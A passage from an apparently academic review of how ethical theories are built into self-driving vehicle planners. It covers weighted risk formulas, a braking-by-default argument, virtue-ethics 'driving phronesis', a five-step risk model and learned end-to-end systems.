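Geisslinger gives three invented cases in which following a single principle leads to a choice that many people would reject. In the first, minimising average risk means exposing one person to a 50 percent chance of the greatest possible harm and the other to no risk, rather than exposing each to a 50 percent chance of harm of 0.6. In the second, following the equality principle means choosing certain harm of the greatest degree for two people over a 10 percent chance of slight harm for one of them. With equal weights, the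 planner's formula avoids both choices.

The combined formula does not correct the third case, in which one option causes certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to another, and the alternative gives each of them a 50 percent chance of the greatest harm. Geisslinger presents the first option as the questionable choice that maximin leads to, and both other principles favour the alternative. But if the power in the maximin term is 1, the first option scores 1.25 and the alternative 1.5, and the formula prefers the lower score. A higher power widens the gap. The maximin term outweighs the other two together, so the formula makes the same choice as maximin alone.

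Equal weights also create a problem with equality. Suppose one person faces a 50 percent chance of harm of 0.8, and a second person is safe. In the alternative, both people face that danger. The maximin term is the same in both cases, so only the other two terms matter. The average risk rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but the difference between the two risks falls from 0.4 to 0, so the total falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A vehicle that picks the lowest total would therefore endanger the second person, although nobody benefits. The problem disappears only if equality has less than half the weight of average risk.

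Both cases show that the theories offset each other's faults only at some weights, and that the equal weights in the 2023 simulations are not a neutral choice. Better weights could fix both cases, so they don't show that combining theories is a mistake.

Changing the weights given to the theories cannot fix a defect they share. Utilitarianism and maximin both favour hitting the motorcyclist who wears a helmet over the one who doesn't. The equality term does too, because that choice makes the difference between the two riders' risks smaller. The planner avoids this result only because its harm estimate does not include whether a rider wears a helmet.

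## How the review has been used and challenged

Later authors have cited the review for facts about the field and borrowed its list of theories, but few have criticized it directly. The more serious challenges are indirect. Some people want vehicles to brake by default or to learn from wise drivers, and some driving software has no hand-written cost function in which to put an ethical theory.

### Braking as the default

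Jan Hölzer works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and wrote an article in *Enter Technico* as a doctoral candidate (Hölzer, 2025). The article criticises a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who had earlier criticised the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues. It cites the review only as background, once to date the field's start to 2014 and once for its finding that most publications do not discuss technical implementation. Hölzer makes a similar complaint about the book.

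Paulo and Kirchmair argue that a self-driving vehicle may change course to avoid a greater harm, for instance by swerving towards one person to save five. Hölzer replies that it should brake by default, mainly because the result of swerving is so uncertain. The vehicle would need a reliable estimate of the danger it creates in the next lane, where drivers may react unpredictably and the sensors may have missed someone. If it leaves the road, it may also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.

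The law already favors braking over swerving. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the vehicle drives itself under limited conditions and can ask a person to take over. Such a vehicle may swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with another road user, and does not force a driver in the other lane to slow down more than they can manage. Hölzer adds that most real dilemmas would probably begin with someone breaking the law, so swerving could move the danger to people who had obeyed it.

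Hölzer also questions the survey evidence that people prefer to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 percent of participants in a study by Bigman and Gray wanted to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse, with 81.6 percent choosing equal treatment and 17.9 percent the larger group. If that is right, the public preference for minimising deaths may depend heavily on whether a survey offers equal treatment as an option.

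Hölzer argues for braking only while vehicles cannot predict what a swerve will do, which is when the argument is strongest. But the argument is based on engineering judgment, because Hölzer gives no crash data comparing braking with swerving. It also applies to few decisions. For example, it does not determine how much room a vehicle should leave a cyclist in regular traffic.

The default closely resembles "stay in the lane and make an emergency stop", the kind of rule the review classifies as deontological. But Hölzer defends it as the best way to reduce risk. Engineers could therefore adopt the rule without deciding which of the two theories is correct.

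### Learning from wise drivers

Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, make fuller use of the review, adopting its list of six theories and its case for combining them. They are warier of replacing moral theory with risk, because risk management contains its own moral assumptions. When the European Union regulated bull bars on cars, for example, it moved some risk from pedestrians to the people inside. The justification was that pedestrians are more vulnerable, a reason that a risk calculation alone could not have provided.

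Their main complaint is that combined approaches neglect virtue ethics. They describe it as peripheral in the literature on self-driving vehicles, partly because it is hard to use for deciding what a vehicle should do in a crash. They think it has more to offer in everyday coordination, such as merging in heavy traffic.

Gibea and Uszkai call the ability they want "driving phronesis", after Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. A driver who has it knows what is permissible in a particular place, and how and when to do it. For example, such a driver who is used to the quick reactions that Bucharest traffic requires would drive less aggressively in Thessaloniki, where more people ride mopeds and scooters.

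One of Gibea and Uszkai's examples is a Bucharest junction where drivers going straight on and drivers turning left share a single lane. At rush hour, drivers in that lane have an informal understanding that they may cross a painted traffic island to reach the lanes beyond it. This breaks the traffic rules, but Gibea and Uszkai report that it frees up a lane without endangering anyone. A vehicle that always obeyed the markings would hold everyone up.

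They do not think a vehicle can really be wise, because it cannot act for the right reasons. Instead, they propose a "functional" version of wisdom, in which people label examples of wise driving and engineers train the software on them. The vehicle would become a "digital duplicate" of an idealised local driver, so it would drive differently in Bucharest, Cairo and New York.

This only partly answers the objection, recorded in the review, that virtue ethics offers no clear process for making decisions. It gives engineers a source of training examples, but the people who label them still have to decide which are wise. Gibea and Uszkai accept that common behaviour is not always good behaviour, and they want pedestrians and cyclists to have a say. Yet they approve of crossing the painted island because it eases traffic and endangers nobody, and a utilitarian could approve of it for the same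 reasons. They have not built or tested such a system.

Some evidence suggests that people judge everyday driving by the driver's character. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, presented ordinary traffic scenes to 457 professional ethicists, some as text and some as video. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether a collision followed. They also ran a study with lay participants. Across the two studies, character had a strong and consistent effect on moral judgments, while the effects of rule-following and collisions were less robust.

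The ethicists also tended to agree about these scenes even when they favoured different moral theories. If this holds more widely, the choice between theories may matter less on an ordinary trip than the review's long lists of objections suggest. The result about character is harder to apply to self-driving vehicles because software has no motives like those of the drivers in the study. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a good driver is rushing an injured passenger to hospital and a bad one is speeding while drunk. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may instead judge a vehicle's character by how it accelerates, brakes and interacts with others.

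### The authors' five-step model

Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) have since proposed a more definite procedure in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their five-step model for dangerous situations combines the review's findings with requirements from laws and technical standards. In their invented example, a vehicle has four possible trajectories, each of which may end in a collision. The table gives the risk to each person, from 0 for no danger to 1 for certain death.

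| Trajectory | Own passenger | Oncoming driver | Driver in front | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the oncoming vehicle | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the vehicle in front | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Towards the pedestrian | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Towards a wall | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

1. The vehicle calculates these risks, along with other aims such as comfort.
2. It compares them with its duties not to endanger anyone, expressed here as a risk of no more than 0.2 per person. Every trajectory breaks this limit for someone, so the vehicle enters a hazard mode in which only risk counts.
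3. It excludes trajectories that combine severe harm with a high probability. In the example, harm above 0.8 is acceptable only if the probability of a collision is no more than 0.6. The pedestrian faces harm of 0.9 with a probability of 0.8, so that trajectory is out.
4. It multiplies each person's risk by a factor for vulnerability, which is 1 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles.
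5. It adds up the adjusted risks, adds up the differences between every pair of people, and gives the two sums equal weight. The lowest score wins.

The three remaining trajectories score 0.38, 0.49 and 0.58, so the vehicle steers towards the oncoming car. Under Hölzer's default, it would instead brake behind the vehicle in front, although Hölzer does not discuss the five-step model. Regulation 157 would also rule out the chosen manoeuvre for a lane-keeping system if it caused a collision with the oncoming car, even though its total risk is lower.

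The example shows how the steps work but not why a vehicle needs all five. The winning trajectory has both the lowest total risk and the smallest differences, so it would win whatever weights the designers chose. It would also win without the exclusion in step 3 or the vulnerability factors in step 4, and a planner that only minimised total risk would choose it too.

The model does settle some questions that the review left open. It puts the theories in order, with duties in step 2, a form of maximin in step 3, and utilitarianism and equality in step 5. Another open question was whether the weights should change in dangerous situations, where the model excludes comfort and progress altogether. To comply with the law, the model also excludes personal characteristics such as age. The vulnerability factor depends only on the type of road user, so it is the same for a cyclist who runs a red light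 as for one who stops. The 2023 planner, by contrast, was designed to give less weight to the risk to a cyclist who runs the light.

The model leaves open most of the numbers that depend on value judgments, including the risk limits for the duties, the thresholds for probability and harm, the classes of road user and their factors, and the weights for total risk and equality. Poszler and colleagues stress that their figures are only illustrations and that real risks must be far smaller. They mention that European legislation uses a value of one death per ten million hours of driving. They suggest that designers could set the numbers by borrowing from limits on radiation exposure, consulting experts, or running surveys. In one earlier survey, Meder and colleagues asked how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before a vehicle may leave its lane.

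The weights matter because equality causes a problem in this model similar to the one in the 2023 planner. With equal weights, the model rates exposing one of four people to a given adjusted risk the same as exposing all four to it. It would expose all four if equality had slightly more weight.

The written steps also include no instruction for when step 3 excludes every trajectory, a case the 2023 planner handled with its validity levels. Poszler and colleagues acknowledge that the whole procedure still needs testing in simulation. They warn that ethical calculations might take about 2 milliseconds per trajectory, which could slow the vehicle's response, and that sensors may miss the people the model is meant to protect.

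### Software that learns to drive

The five-step model and the review's three-layer model both suit software that lists possible trajectories and scores them with a formula. An "end-to-end" system instead uses a neural network, trained on recorded driving, to turn camera images directly into driving decisions. If the network learns by imitation, it is trained to do what the human driver did. The finished software may have no separate term for a cyclist's risk, which would leave designers no weight to adjust.

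Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, argue that learned systems still need explicit goals. Training a network already requires a goal function, a formula that measures how good its output is. Developers also rely on goals to choose training data and test the result. To protect pedestrians, for example, they can include more crossings and school zones in the data, then check whether the vehicle stops at crossings. If nobody states the ethical goals, training may favour efficiency over safety without anyone realising.

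They recommend a hybrid system in which neural networks would recognise objects and predict movements, while a part with explicit rules and an ethical goal function would plan the path. Developers would be responsible for technical performance and regulators for checking the goals. To write the goal function, researchers would ask members of the public to rank considerations such as physical harm, psychological harm and legality, and to add any that were missing.

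This is a good argument for stating goals openly, but it does not show that a network that plans the path itself could never follow them. Gros and colleagues use GAIA-1, a model from the company Wayve, as their main example of a learned driving system. But they describe GAIA-1 as generating video by predicting what comes next, which is different from choosing a trajectory. They also concede that handwritten rules are expensive to produce and hard to maintain.

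*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing an extra component that learns from human preferences after the main training, because a fixed formula for ethics would be brittle and contentious. The component has a utilitarian version and a Kantian version, so someone still has to choose a theory. Relying on human feedback also brings back the difficulties of descriptive ethics.

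Engineers could still apply the review's approach to a learned system. They could penalise risk during training, so that the network learns to avoid trajectories that put cyclists in too much danger. They could also have it generate several trajectories and use rules and risk limits to exclude some of them before the vehicle moves. But they could not calculate, as they can with a written formula, when a heavier weight on the largest risk will make the vehicle give a cyclist more room. They would have to simulate many cyclists and measure how much room the vehicle leaves.

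Those measurements would mean little without a standard to compare them with. Drawing on work by Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair, Hölzer argues that developers would have to test learning systems against a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, and that nobody has yet found one. The theories in the review could help people write that definition, even if developers never program any of them into a vehicle.
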